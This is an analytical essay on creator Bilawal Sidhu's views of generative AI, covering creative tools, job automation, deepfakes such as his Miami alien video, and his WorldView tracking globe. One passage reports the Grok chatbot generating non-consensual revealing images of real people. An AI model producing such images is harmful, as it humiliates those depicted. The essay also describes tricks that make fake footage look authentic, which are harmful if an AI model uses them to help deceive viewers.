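# Bilawal Sidhu's views on the promise and dangers of AI

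## Sidhu's work and the case for AI as a creative tool

Bilawal Sidhu is a visual-effects creator, technology commentator and former Google product manager who hosted *The TED AI Show*, an artificial intelligence podcast that began in May 2024. He is known for short videos that put fantastic things into realistic footage. He makes many of them with generative AI, which produces text, images, video, sound, 3D models or code from a description or an example. He argues that these tools let almost anyone make effects that were once reserved for Hollywood. He also worries, often in the same interview, about what will happen to creators once everyone has them.

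Sidhu took up visual effects at 11. He told the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy on the podcast *Infinite Loops* in August 2024 that he was making Flash animations when he saw the television programme *Mega Movie Magic* and realized that the same computer could produce images that looked real. YouTube did not exist yet, so he bought thick manuals with CD-ROMs in the back to learn the software. He later spent six years at Google as a senior product manager. There, according to *fxpodcast #371*, from the visual-effects trade publication fxguide, he helped to build virtual-reality cameras and worked on Immersive View, a 3D mode of Google Maps. In Stackforce's *Bilawal Sidhu*, he also lists work on augmented reality, which lays digital objects over a camera's view of the world. MacColl's *The Creator Who Quit Google to Experiment With AI* describes how, toward the end of his time there, he experimented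 at night after his day job as a product manager.

*The TED AI Show* followed, and its trailer, in TED Audio Collective's *The TED AI Show*, announced a start on 21 May and a tour of AI's "promises and perils". Most episodes were interviews of half an hour to an hour with a single expert, executive, journalist or artist. Sidhu put the total at 25 interviews in a conversation with the games executive Radoff (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Livestream*. The last interview, with the mapping pioneer Brian McClendon, came out on 21 January 2025. Sidhu teased a second season at the end of that episode, but none has appeared. The later entries in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The TED AI Show* are episodes of other podcasts, two from April 2025 and one from July 2026.

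Sidhu's investments and paid work are tied to the tools he discusses. fxguide confirms that he is a scout for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and an angel investor in young AI companies. A scout finds startups for a venture firm and often invests small sums of the firm's money in them. In Intro's *Bilawal Sidhu*, a profile on a site where he sells advice at $500 for a fifteen-minute call, he names some of the companies: Pika Labs, Convai, Backbone and Simulon. He also reports having more than 1.5 million subscribers and 500 million views. In April 2025 he told Radoff he was making sponsored content for Adobe, which sells Photoshop and the effects program After Effects. In the same conversation he gave Pika as an example of a tool that reduces a complicated After Effects job to a couple of clicks.

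This means his praise for a product deserves less weight than the several complaints he has made about the industry, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

### From a chain of tools to a description

Sidhu's case rests mainly on what he calls democratization, in which tools become cheap and simple enough for people without specialist training. He told O'Shaughnessy that it has come in three waves. The first was YouTube, where by his rough guess about one percent of users made videos, since they still had to learn editing, cameras and lighting. TikTok let people film and edit on a phone, which raised the share to somewhere between 15 and 40 percent. It also solved what he calls the blank canvas problem, because a newcomer could join a running theme instead of inventing one. The third wave is generative AI. In his 2023 TED talk, which the podcast feed carries as TED Tech's *The AI-powered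 tools supercharging your imagination*, he demonstrated it with 3D scans that let a viewer redesign a real place, often within minutes.

To put an invented object into real footage, an artist used to have to reconstruct the camera's movement, cut the actors out of the background, model the object, light it to match the scene, render it and blend the layers. In this process, which Sidhu calls a waterfall, each step had its own program and could not start until the previous one was finished.

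Generative AI changed still-image work first. An artist using DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, could erase part of a picture and describe what should go there. In *Creative Technology and Generative AI with Bilawal Sidhu*, an earlier talk with Radoff (2023), Sidhu recalled being surprised that the new patch had the right shadows, reflections and lens blur. A job that used to take three or four hours now took one minute, because the model matched the light and perspective, which had been most of the work.

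Video took longer. In early 2023, just after the release of ControlNet, Sidhu made the video in which he restyled his parents' living room. An image generator given only a text prompt produces a different room each time. ControlNet lets the user add a guide, such as an outline or a depth map, an image that records how far away each point is. The sofa then stays in place while its material and style change. Sidhu told O'Shaughnessy that this was far richer than text alone, since a trained artist could feed in drawings or 3D models to "tame the chaos".

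Video is harder because small differences between frames show up as flicker if the generator restyles each frame separately. Soon after the living-room video, Sidhu built a pipeline that combined ControlNet with EbSynth, a program that applies the look of one restyled frame to its neighbours. He described the pipeline to Radoff as "hacky". The company Kaiber then turned a similar method into a product.

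Some of the first expertise to become obsolete was itself new. People had recently learned to connect specialized models in a program such as ComfyUI, add small style models, and balance their weights. By April 2025, a user could upload a picture to ChatGPT and ask for it in the style of the game Roblox. Sidhu said that outsiders did not appreciate how hard this had been to get right a year earlier.

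His most ambitious example from that spring is a language model operating Blender, a professional 3D program. The model connects to Blender through the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic that lets language models operate other software. The user gives Claude, Anthropic's model, a reference picture and describes the scene. Claude identifies the objects the scene needs, requests each one from a service that generates 3D models from text, then places the results in Blender and adjusts them over several rounds. A beginner who would have spent two or three weeks on tutorials gets a first presentable image much sooner, along with a scene of their own to take apart and learn from.

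Later in the same conversation, Sidhu took some of this back, telling Radoff that such demonstrations were "pretty cherry picked" and that anyone who set one up would find that a human still had to do much of the work to get a good result. The caveat matters because Sidhu supports the claim with demonstrations and his own experience, and gives no timed comparison between a beginner with Claude and a beginner with a tutorial. In April 2025, the Blender example was good evidence that a newcomer could reach a first draft quickly, but weak evidence that the newcomer could finish the job.

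In 2024 Sidhu named two obstacles to making a good long film with AI: people and places changed from one generated clip to the next, and a director could not alter one detail of a video while keeping everything else. He still expected a breakthrough film eventually, though he thought the AI remake of *Terminator 2* he had watched was "really bad". On 14 April 2026 he and the effects artist Sam Wickert gave a live demonstration aimed at giving directors more control. According to TED's *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026), the director steered the AI like a game controller and chose the angles directly instead of relying on a text prompt. TED hosted the demonstration and employs Sidhu as its technology curator, so its account is not independent. The demonstration it describes does fit Sidhu's earlier prediction that researchers and toolmakers would together return control to the artist.

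### Which skills were real

Sidhu dismisses the common objection that people who let a machine run Blender never learn Blender. "I don't think those are actually skills," he told Radoff. In his view, knowing which menu holds which command only compensates for the limits of older technology, and he compared the interface of such programs to the cockpit of an F-35. He considers the real skills to be arranging a scene, lighting it well and compositing (blending the rendered layers into a finished picture), which a person can develop without the manual drudgery. Radoff offered compilers as a precedent, since they freed most programmers from thinking about the inner parts of a processor.

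Sidhu's distinction between skill and mere limitation is largely sound, but the line is less stable than he makes it sound. In 2025 he listed lighting as a real skill, yet in 2023 he had been impressed that DALL-E 2 could match the light. The two statements fit together only if the lasting skill is deciding what the light should do, while the machine takes over making it consistent. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how a beginner develops such judgement, since Sidhu developed his by doing the work by hand for years. He half concedes this when he recommends still learning the established programs, partly because someone who knows what After Effects can do gives better instructions to a human editor or an AI.

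Sidhu's list does not include taste, which often comes up in this debate. Claire Silver, an anonymous artist who works with AI, claims that taste has replaced skill as the barrier to making art, according to Creativity Squared. Silver was a guest on Sidhu's podcast, The TED AI Show, in the episode *AI may take jobs* (2024). O'Shaughnessy also puts great weight on taste and expects new platforms to compete on it.

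### Faster tools, longer hours

Sidhu can do a week's work in an afternoon, but he told Radoff that his experience had been "the opposite" of having more free time. He made more things, for more platforms. He would never have made some of them, including a viral clip of aliens at a Miami mall, if they had taken a week.

In the *Infinite Loops* interview, Sidhu warned that AI can push creators into a race to publish more. A creator sees a rival put out ten videos a week and uses AI to make fifteen, and the rival responds by making more. Nobody knows which video the recommendation system will favour, so everyone publishes more to improve their chances. Sidhu called the result an "exhausting treadmill". He had expected creators to use AI more for chores and keep the creative work for themselves, but he saw them using it mostly to come up with ideas and repackage old material.

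The logic is sound because a faster tool gives its first users an advantage that shrinks as others adopt it, while the audience's time stays roughly the same. This limits the benefits of democratization. Cheap tools let more people make a film without giving more people an audience or an income, and Sidhu said that each wave had made it harder to break through the noise. He put his earnings from Twitter at perhaps $100 every two weeks, which he noted is not a living.

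He was also unsure that audiences would reward care. He imagined a split like the one between organic groceries and fast food, with a minority paying extra for human-made work, and feared that most people would be content with the fast food. As a remedy, he suggested to O'Shaughnessy that platforms optimize for something like creators' well-being instead of viewing time and revenue. He did not know what the right measure would be, and he saw that the companies' incentives worked against the idea.

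### Consent, payment and craft

Many artists object to generative AI because developers trained it on their work without permission or payment. Sidhu used to answer that everything is a remix. In the *Infinite Loops* interview, O'Shaughnessy argued at length that artists have always learned by copying, citing art students who sit in museums painting their own versions of a Rembrandt. O'Shaughnessy also had an interest in the matter, having chaired Stability AI, a developer of image generators. No critic of the technology took part, and Sidhu presented the artists' side.

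He said his position had shifted. He objected that AI companies first train on everything anyone can open in a browser, which they call "publicly available data", then raise venture capital on the strength of the model, and only afterwards sign licences with owners who have lawyers, such as large publishers and stock-photo libraries. The unknown illustrator or YouTuber, he said, is left "holding the bag". Sidhu contrasted this with the prosecution of Aaron Swartz, the programmer American authorities charged over the mass downloading of academic articles. Such downloading now looked innocuous to him compared with companies scraping the public internet and selling the result for $20 a month.

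Sidhu gave two reasons to doubt a marketplace that would pay creators whenever a model draws on their work. First, tracing an output back to particular training images is technically very hard. Even removing the duplicates from LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of images and captions, is a large undertaking. Second, even if tracing worked, each creator would receive only "a fraction of a fraction of a cent." O'Shaughnessy agreed that nobody had a working payment model but trusted markets to find one.

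Sidhu still favoured the technology. He thought that giving many people a means of expression that few had before would be, on balance, a "disproportionately good thing". He was sure that solutions to the ethical problems existed, but he did not name one that would pay anybody. He did mention a suggestion from the Google researcher Jon Barron to train an image generator only on pictures of the real world, to see how much it could do without any art. This experiment would be useful because, if the model performed well, artists could no longer say that its abilities came mainly from their work. But photographs have authors too, so using them would still raise the question of permission.

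This is the weakest part of his case, and he seems to know it. A large benefit to new creators can outweigh the loss to existing ones overall, but that gives existing creators no reason to accept the loss, especially when the companies have already shown that they can pay by compensating the big publishers.

Sidhu is more confident about the objection that craft is being lost, and has better examples. He pointed out to O'Shaughnessy that the recent *Top Gun* film, advertised as shot in real jets, contains some 2,400 visual-effects shots, and that a typical formation was one real aircraft and three digital ones. Guitarists insist on valve amplifiers although, to his ear, digital models come close. Film-makers were angry when George Lucas shot *Star Wars* on digital cameras. He thinks the loudest opponents of AI images romanticize older methods in the same way, though they tend to paint in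 Photoshop or on a tablet, which earlier purists disliked.

The examples show that people overrate handmade work and often cannot tell it apart from digital work, but they are less help against the artists' main grievance. An illustrator can accept everything Sidhu says about amplifiers and still object that nobody asked permission to train AI on their work. By contrast, the studio hired effects artists to make the digital jets in *Top Gun*, and Lucas's new cameras did not need other directors' films to work.

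## The automation of creative and computer work

Sidhu expects AI to take over more and more of the work that studios hire effects artists to do, along with much other computer work. "Tasks that you can do on a computer will increasingly be automated," he told Radoff in April 2025. He saw no sign of the trend stopping and urged people to adapt early. He had recently misjudged the timing in his own trade, and he did not say when any particular job would be automated.

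### The surprise of Sora and Veo 2

In early 2023, Sidhu felt that his home-made method for restyling video was state of the art, and he thought it would be some time before anyone solved video and 3D. OpenAI then previewed its text-to-video model Sora in February 2024, and Google followed in December with its own, Veo 2. Sidhu told Radoff that Veo 2 "really rocked me" because it made him expect AI to match sooner the skills he had spent years learning.

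He also changed his mind about how the technology would develop. He used to think that artists could control the result only if the computer had an explicit 3D description of the scene, with every object and its position. A video generator produces the picture without one. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has predicted that within five to ten years computers will generate every pixel instead of rendering it from a 3D model. Sidhu now considered that estimate conservative, though he pointed out that Huang would be selling the chips. He cited Genie 2, a Google DeepMind system that turns a single image into a playable world lasting up to a minute, and Luma AI, a startup that had switched from 3D capture to video generation.

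Radoff countered with an argument from Tejas Kulkarni, whose company builds AI models for 3D. Kulkarni expects video models to develop something like 3D internally anyway, because it is an efficient way to represent a scene. Sidhu replied that he didn't know the right answer.

He responded to being wrong by shortening his forecasts. He told Radoff that he had a decent idea of the next six to twelve months and that everything beyond was fog. Advances build on each other in ways he cannot foresee, and some of the important ones are not technical. For instance, when the industry settled on the Model Context Protocol as a standard, many existing programs became able to work with language models. He had also watched his podcast guests revise their predictions over the course of a season.

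This is a sensible rule for choosing tools. Sidhu said he had been using the AI search engine Perplexity heavily two or three months earlier and had since drifted to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The rule is less useful to a student choosing a four-year degree, who has to bet on a date too far ahead to predict with confidence. Sidhu does not always follow it himself. Calling Huang's estimate conservative is a forecast about the 2030s, and in the same conversation he thought 3D work still had some time left and virtual and augmented reality had "a bunch of time left". He had made the same kind of guess about video in 2023.

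### Advice to the students at Harvard

Shortly before he spoke to Radoff, Sidhu gave a talk at Harvard's Graduate School of Design, where people kept asking him how to prepare. The first of his four suggestions was to play with the tools. Some of his friends dismiss people who refuse as "the Luddite crew". Sidhu is more sympathetic, because it feels strange when the thing you grew up learning becomes a commodity. He thinks this happened first to image artists, then to writers, and was by then reaching people in visual effects. Still, he admits that he tries to cause a little "positive anxiety" so that people start using the tools.

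Sidhu calls this kind of play sandbox mode, because the results are like sandcastles that the next wave will wash away. Its purpose is to produce happy accidents worth keeping. The second part of his advice is what he calls architect mode, in which a person uses those discoveries to build something definite, such as a video or a software product. He believes that alternating between the two modes makes people less anxious and trains adaptability, which he considers the most important skill. He mentioned his friend Riley Brown, who went from business marketing to TikTok and then became known for vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI.

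Sidhu also told the students to build an "island of influence", a group of people who trust what they publish. The group need not be large. He knows mapping specialists whose 10,000 to 20,000 followers include senior people at the big companies in the field, and he said this had brought them opportunities. He recommended publishing about one's real interests, in whatever medium comes naturally, instead of studying what the algorithm rewards. He thought building a following was urgent because automated accounts would soon flood the platforms with material that nobody could tell from the rest, and newcomers would then struggle to earn anyone's trust. Radoff added that people who publish their work also find out what is wrong with it.

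Sidhu's last piece of advice was to learn established software such as Photoshop, Blender or the mapping program ArcGIS. This helps people give better instructions and shows them how professionals normally do the job, and therefore which steps they can now drop. He was arguing against his own part of social media, where people get attention by announcing that Excel or Hollywood is "cooked". He told Radoff that it was still early and that people had not yet tried even the obvious combinations of existing tools.

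Sidhu's own work a year later supports the last point. In 2026 he built WorldView, a 3D globe showing live public tracking data, in three days. An unsigned profile quotes a LinkedIn post from that April in which he added that he had also spent six years at Google. He had worked on 3D maps there, so he knew what to ask for. A beginner using the same AI would have had the speed but not the experience, so Sidhu's output may not show what the tools will do for someone else.

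### Ten thousand engineers

Early in the conversation with Radoff, Sidhu passed on a forecast from an unnamed person at a large AI lab, who had told him that in ten years the technology industry would consist of about 1,000 product managers, 5,000 designers and perhaps 10,000 engineers. Sidhu's reaction was "Holy shit what is everyone else going to do." Radoff was not sure he accepted the argument but wanted to think it over. Just before Sidhu shared the forecast, Radoff had relayed a more cheerful view from the founder of Perplexity, that AI will make everybody's time more valuable.

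They agreed to come back to the subject but never properly did. With a couple of minutes left, Radoff asked Sidhu for his vision of the future. Sidhu said he was still figuring it out, and talked about the physical and digital worlds merging.

The forecast is very weak evidence. It comes second-hand from an anonymous source, Sidhu gave none of the reasoning behind it, and Google alone employs more engineers today than the whole industry would under the forecast. But it does show that Sidhu had become more worried. In 2024 he had complained to O'Shaughnessy, in *How to unite reality with imagination*, that people were "so quick to fast-forward to the replacement scenario". He gave the example of a teacher whose AI assistant answers pupils' questions on a Sunday, which extends the teacher's reach without taking the job. He accepted that AI might replace some creators of minor content, but thought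 that perhaps that content should have been automated anyway.

### The Canva interview

In August 2025 Sidhu interviewed Cameron Adams, co-founder and chief product officer of Canva, on the *Bilawal Sidhu Podcast*. Canva makes simple online design software that 240 million people use every month. In his introduction Sidhu promised to explore "why AI might just create more creative jobs, not less". He was previewing his guest's argument, so the remark is not evidence that he had changed his mind since April.

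Near the end, Sidhu himself raised the worry, which he said many people share, that generative AI will shrink creative work. He added that countless businesses credit Canva with giving them a professional voice they could not otherwise have afforded, and asked Adams whether he expected creative work to expand or contract over the next decade. By mentioning those businesses, Sidhu had already supplied half of the answer Adams would want to give. A decade is also ten times as far ahead as Sidhu trusts himself to forecast.

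Adams expected creative work to expand overall. He said people had asked since Canva's launch whether it meant the death of creativity, but designers' jobs had increased instead of going "off a cliff". Instead of laying out every business card, a designer can create a template that lets colleagues make good ones. He conceded that AI would change what designers, sound engineers and podcast interviewers do, but called it "a level up for everyone".

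This argument has some merit, since a shopkeeper who makes a poster in Canva and would never have hired a designer has taken nobody's job. Adams also said that design teams often bring Canva into their companies themselves, so that the sales and personnel departments can use the brand the designers created. But he gave no employment figures, and most of the 240 million users are not paid to design anything. A sales manager who now makes her own slides, for example, is doing more creative work but does not have a creative job.

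Sidhu did not press Adams on any of this. He then asked what advice Adams had for the next generation, and Adams recommended learning to judge ideas and to work with an audience, while leaving the dull middle of the process to AI. Sidhu could have challenged Adams with statements from earlier in the interview. Adams had said that small businesses took up Canva partly to save money, that its spreadsheet feature could turn one design into 500 within minutes, and that its coding feature could replace months of back-and-forth with an engineering team. People used to be paid to do some of that work. Sidhu could also have raised the lab employee's forecast, which had alarmed him only four months before.

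### When everyone follows the advice

Some of Sidhu's advice to the students works best when few people follow it. Having fifteen thousand followers helps a mapping specialist find opportunities partly because most mapping specialists have far fewer. If they all posted three times a week, they would end up on the treadmill Sidhu warned of in 2024, and employers would have no more vacancies than before. Similarly, skill with AI tools affects who gets a job more than how many jobs there are. Other benefits, such as the feedback Radoff described or the habit of adapting, remain when everyone follows the advice. The advice is therefore good for the person who takes it, but it leaves open Sidhu's own question about what everyone else will do.

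How much paid work remains depends largely on how much more customers will buy once it becomes cheap. If AI cuts a ten-hour design job to two hours, clients must order five times as many designs to keep designers' paid hours the same. O'Shaughnessy is hopeful, arguing that cheap production will let people make a good living in niches where the audience was once too small to cover the cost.

Sidhu's account of television, in the same conversation, gives a reason for doubt. A writer on *Seinfeld* could be paid for years as broadcasters repeated the show, whereas streaming services now prefer to pay a flat fee and keep the rest. As he saw it, competition from YouTube was also pushing them to make many productions for about a million dollars each instead of a few for fifteen to fifty million. More people may get to make a programme but each earn less from it, and a count of creative jobs would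 not measure that loss of income.

Evidence that AI can do paid work has become much stronger since Sidhu spoke to Radoff. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, on real paid freelance projects. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges rate its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

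These results support Sidhu's prediction better than the demonstrations he showed in 2025, which mostly produced a promising first draft. The index tests for what a client pays for, which is a finished project of professional quality. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent took thirteen months, which makes his reluctance to forecast beyond a year look wise. The best model still fell short on more than half of the projects, so a client needs somebody who can tell the good results from the bad. Most jobs also involve finding out what the client wants.

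The effect on employment so far is harder to establish. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) covers a November 2026 report from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. It attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI only as a possible cause.

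Their caution is justified. Companies that overhired during the pandemic or later faced higher interest rates would also have stopped hiring. As late as October 2025, the best agent could complete almost none of the freelance projects, so agents taking over whole jobs can hardly explain the early part of the fall. Employers may have hired less because AI made their existing staff faster, or because they expected it to, but the totals cannot show whether they did.

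In *Is AI going to lead to mass unemployment and increasing inequality?*, the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, gives less alarming figures. It reports that 89.4 percent of firms that adopted AI in 2025 said it had not changed their number of employees, and about 70 percent of those planning to adopt it expected no change. These percentages count businesses, not workers, and a manager who stops using a freelancer could truthfully report no change in staff. They also come from a year when agents were far weaker than they are now.

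If AI is behind the missing jobs, beginners have the most to fear. Radoff compared AI to a team of talented interns that gets results much faster than human ones, and Sidhu said he had "nailed it". An employer who agrees has less reason to take on human interns. Sidhu told Radoff about a digital media graduate from the University of Pennsylvania who wanted a career like his but planned to take a product job at JPMorgan first. He thought this was a poor use of her training and urged her to start building an audience. She could do that in the evenings, as he had at Google. If the shortfall in white-collar work consists of people who never got hired, taking the job was a better decision than he thought.

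## Fabricated media and surveillance

The tools that let Sidhu do a week's work in an afternoon also make it easier to deceive people and to watch them. His own projects have involved both. In January 2024, a joke video he made convinced some viewers that aliens had visited Miami, and two years later he built a web page that imitates a spy agency's screens.

### Aliens at a Miami mall

On 1 January 2024 dozens of police officers went to Bayside Marketplace, an outdoor mall in Miami, where about 50 teenagers were looting shops and shooting fireworks at people. Clips of the police cars and some shadowy figures then fed a rumour about aliens, according to *Aliens at a Miami mall?*, a PolitiFact fact-check (Swann, 2024). By 5 January the police were denying the rumour on Instagram. Officer Rafael Horta said the giant alien in one popular video was "just a person walking with a shadow" (WLRN,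 2024).

Sidhu had watched people enlarge grainy helicopter footage and point to four dots. He told O'Shaughnessy that he wondered what aliens ten or twelve feet tall would look like, and decided to show them. He looks for subjects that are already widely discussed on social media. An earlier video about the "Raid Area 51" meme, a joke plan to storm an American military base, had helped his TikTok account take off in the same way.

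He used to film real footage for such clips. Now he can plan the shots in Midjourney, an image generator, and animate the pictures with a video generator such as Runway, Pika or Luma. He finishes the clip in After Effects, where he adds a slight handheld shake and lowers the picture quality to make it look more authentic. He also adds sirens and a helicopter to the soundtrack, which he thinks makes a huge difference.

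The Miami video took him a couple of hours on a weekend, and O'Shaughnessy reports that it had 11 million views on TikTok within 24 hours. If it had taken a week to make, much of the audience would have moved on, because a rumour like this lasts only days. Convincing effects used to take so much work that few people would make them for a passing joke, which protected the public a little. Official denials gave less protection. New Year's Day was a Monday, and by that weekend, the earliest he could have made the video, the police had already said that there were no aliens.

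Sidhu said most viewers found the video funny and compared it to *Attack on Titan*, a Japanese series about man-eating giants. But "a bunch of people" believed it and said they had known all along. "That's where I get a little worried," he said. This is his impression, and nobody seems to have counted how many viewers believed the video.

Sidhu defends the video by saying that the aliens were too absurd to fool most people. That is plausible, but the camera shake, poor picture and sirens were there to make them believable, and he says he wants viewers to ask whether his videos are real. He handled another alien video more safely. It played on a meme about an airline passenger who shouted that someone on board was not real, then cut to a shot from a Scooby-Doo film, which revealed the joke to anyone who watched that far.

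A caption saying AI had made the Miami video would have helped only some viewers. O'Shaughnessy is not on TikTok and saw the video because several friends sent it to him. A copy shared this way can easily lose its caption and account name, along with any hint that the account belongs to an effects artist.

### Whose job it is to spot a fake

O'Shaughnessy asked Sidhu whether deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered media that pass for real recordings, would make people stop believing in truth. Sidhu said he worried about it but did not expect it. He said that phones already shaped what people saw of the world, that misinformation had spread through Facebook and WhatsApp groups for years, and that people were getting better at doubting it. In mid-2024 he thought most fakes on the big platforms were still "shallow fakes", such as an old photograph of a politician presented as a new one. A reverse image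 search can find the source of such a photograph, but it is much less useful for a generated picture, which has no original to find.

Sidhu did not expect people to keep spotting fakes by eye. The best AI still images no longer had six-fingered hands, he said, and video was close to the same standard. O'Shaughnessy recalled that Stability AI had considered offering a prize for software that detects fakes and giving the winning program to news organizations for free. Sidhu pointed out that anyone who obtains an open detector can train a new generator against it until the detector no longer catches the results. He compared this to computer security, where companies keep repairing holes and expect attackers to find more.

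Sidhu had more faith in the old method of checking whether anyone else recorded the same event. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, he saw users gather enough evidence to discredit some of the false material circulating.

This works well for a shooting in front of a crowd with cameras, but it would have worked less well for the alien hoax in Miami. According to Miami New Times' *Florida Alien Invasion Hoax Mastermind Reveals All*, Anthony Po, a YouTube prankster with 1.7 million followers, flooded social media with comments from fake accounts claiming to have seen the aliens. Anybody who tried to check Sidhu's video could have found these comments, along with genuine footage of many police cars. A second video from another angle would be better evidence than a comment, but AI tools that let a director choose the camera angle, like the one Sidhu helped demonstrate at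 TED in 2026, may make such a video easier to fake too.

Sidhu devoted the first episode of his podcast, The TED AI Show, to fabricated media. In *Is AI destroying our sense of reality?* (2024), he talks with Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, an organization that helps people use video to defend human rights. The episode's description opens with the question "Could you spot a deepfake?" Six months earlier, Gregory had argued in a talk that this burden should move from individual users to the systems that make and carry the material. WITNESS's *SAM GREGORY ON AI AND TRUST AT TED DEMOCRACY* (2023) summarizes the talk, in which he used cases from the group's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force.

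Sidhu and Gregory also disagree about public doubt. Sidhu is encouraged when people "stop and assume like, 'Nah, this looks fake.'" Gregory fears that habit because he expects realistic deepfakes to become so common that people dismiss things that really happened. His concern makes sense given his work with footage of abuses, since a soldier filmed beating a prisoner benefits if people's first thought is that AI made the video. Sidhu would presumably want people who doubt a video to check it, but dismissing it is much quicker than checking it properly, which can take hours.

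Sidhu and WITNESS agree more about records of origin. Sidhu welcomed C2PA, a technical standard supported by Adobe and others that attaches a record of a file's origin and edits to the file. Such a record helps only if the app that shows the video preserves and displays it. WITNESS, responding to draft rules in India, wants disclosure to cover how people made something and how they use it, as well as whether it is AI. Sidhu's videos illustrate the need, since an AI label alone would not distinguish a real street with one digital alien from a fully generated scene.

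Sidhu said that if the problem cannot be solved when a fake is made, it has to be solved when the fake is distributed. He thought the large platforms had "all the incentives" to do this, but they were slower than he had expected. Gregory disagrees with relying on them. "We cannot regulate AI by only regulating intermediaries," he said in the WITNESS statement, which calls for transparency, provenance and accountability at every stage, including from the companies that build the models.

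Gregory has the stronger argument. Sidhu complained in the same interview that platforms optimize for viewing time and revenue, and a fake that people enjoy increases both. TikTok carried the Miami video to millions of people in a day. A platform may lose users or advertisers if it fills up with deception, but those losses come later and no single clip causes them.

Fabricated images can also harm people without deceiving anyone. Flora Lichtman, the host of Science Friday, described how Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated images of real people in transparent bikinis without their consent. Such images humiliate the people in them even if every viewer knows they are fake, so better judgement among viewers would not help. The company could have helped by making Grok refuse the requests.

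Lichtman also mentioned fake pictures of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in custody, which spread right after American forces captured him. These would have been hard to catch with Sidhu's method, because every news organization would have confirmed that Maduro was in custody, and a reader could easily have taken this as confirmation of the pictures.

Sidhu returned to political fakes that September in The TED AI Show's *Humanity's first AI election w/ WIRED's Vittoria Elliott* (2024), made in a year when more than 50 countries held elections. According to its description, the episode also covered uses of AI that don't involve forgery, such as bots that read thousands of documents to make policy decisions.

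### A spy's map in a browser

WorldView, the 3D globe that Sidhu built in early 2026 with up to eight AI agents, uses real information. It runs in a web browser and combines feeds of flights, satellites and traffic cameras. He later used it to reconstruct the strikes on Iran.

The data is publicly available. Most aircraft broadcast their position by radio, and volunteers with cheap receivers collect the signals. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a program can use published measurements to calculate where one was at a given minute. Many cities put their traffic cameras online. Combining these sources on a map lets people find out things they couldn't learn from any one source, such as which satellites were passing over a city when airliners began to avoid it.

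WorldView also has visual filters. In *WorldView*, a discussion on the Privacy Guides privacy forum, a user lists night vision, thermal imaging, the scan lines of an old monitor and the flat colours of Japanese animation. Like the camera shake in the Miami video, these filters change how a picture looks without adding information. The thermal filter, for example, does not measure the temperature of a street. This is harmless when someone is exploring a globe for fun, but viewers of a war reconstruction need to know which parts come from recorded data and which are the author's guesses. The recorded data can have large gaps, because an aircraft that switches off its transmitter disappears from the public feeds, and a bomber on a raid has good reason to switch it off.

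In an essay on his site Spatial Intelligence about the project, Sidhu argues that the public has only recently gained access to an old capability. He thinks this access turns surveillance into sousveillance, in which ordinary people watch those in power.

The history of satellite photography supports him on the first two points. According to The New Atlantis' *The Open Sky*, the first American satellite pictures of the Soviet Union, in 1960, showed objects as small as about 40 feet across, and within a decade the limit was 6 feet. Analysts examined the pictures by hand. Since then, launches have become much cheaper, private companies have begun selling images, and machine learning has taken over much of the searching, so one person can now attempt work that used to require a government agency.

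At that point, the public could only watch Sidhu use WorldView. Forum users in *WorldView* first asked where to find a link to the tool, but there wasn't one. Another user explained that it was a prototype and that Sidhu's video told people to stay tuned. Others could still build their own version from the same feeds.

### Who watches whom

Sousveillance with public data can work. In 2022 a student named Jack Sweeney was using flight signals to post the movements of Elon Musk's private jet, which Musk strongly disliked. A reconstruction of an air war could be more important, because it would give the public a source besides military briefings. A recorded track can disprove a government's denial that its aircraft were in a certain place, however much else the government knows.

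However, Musk had bought Twitter by then, and the company suspended the account that tracked his jet. Musk controlled the site where people read Sweeney's data. States have far more power. They hold phone records, bank records and data from their own satellites, and they can arrest people or bomb them. A citizen who finds evidence of a crime on a public map still needs a court or a newspaper willing to take it up. Where neither exists, the evidence may mainly put the citizen in danger.

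Governments can also use the new tools and combine the public feeds with their private data. The public can then see more than before while the state's advantage stays the same or grows. Sidhu's argument is therefore strong as a claim about exposing particular lies but much weaker as a claim about the balance of power.

The traffic cameras fit the argument worst. Most of the people they film are ordinary drivers and pedestrians who hold no power over anyone. A single camera reveals little about them, but someone who records many cameras and adds software that recognizes a particular car can follow its owner around a city. A jealous former partner could do this as easily as a journalist. It isn't sousveillance merely because a private person is doing it.

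The project drew a reply from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. His reply suggests that WorldView was similar enough to Palantir's product to interest someone who knows that product well. It doesn't show whether the public gains, and Palantir's customers include the institutions that sousveillance is supposed to watch. Sidhu admitted that the implications were unclear, which is more accurate than the confident version of his argument.

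He is now building a product, SpatialOS, on the same idea. In an essay passage quoted in *WorldView*, he says he has long been thinking about "the next version" of what he worked on at Google. That is a reasonable ambition for a founder, but it differs from giving the public a way to watch the powerful. Armies, insurers and shipping firms can pay much more for a live picture of the world than a volunteer investigating an air strike can, and a business tends to develop the features its best-paying customers want.

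A successful company would also collect its own information. On his blog Pluralistic, the writer Cory Doctorow argues from Edward Snowden's revelations that governments spy most effectively by raiding the data technology companies have gathered. Any government can already get public flight tracks, but a log of what each user looked up could be worth raiding, because it might show that a reporter had spent a week studying one airfield. SpatialOS would be a safer tool for watching the powerful if it kept no such log, or kept it only on the user's own computer.

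## Catastrophic risk and regulation in Sidhu's interviews

Sidhu has said plainly that AI companies need rules from outside. He has been much less definite about whether AI could escape human control or kill people on a large scale. He raises those subjects mostly in questions to guests, which may not reflect his own views.

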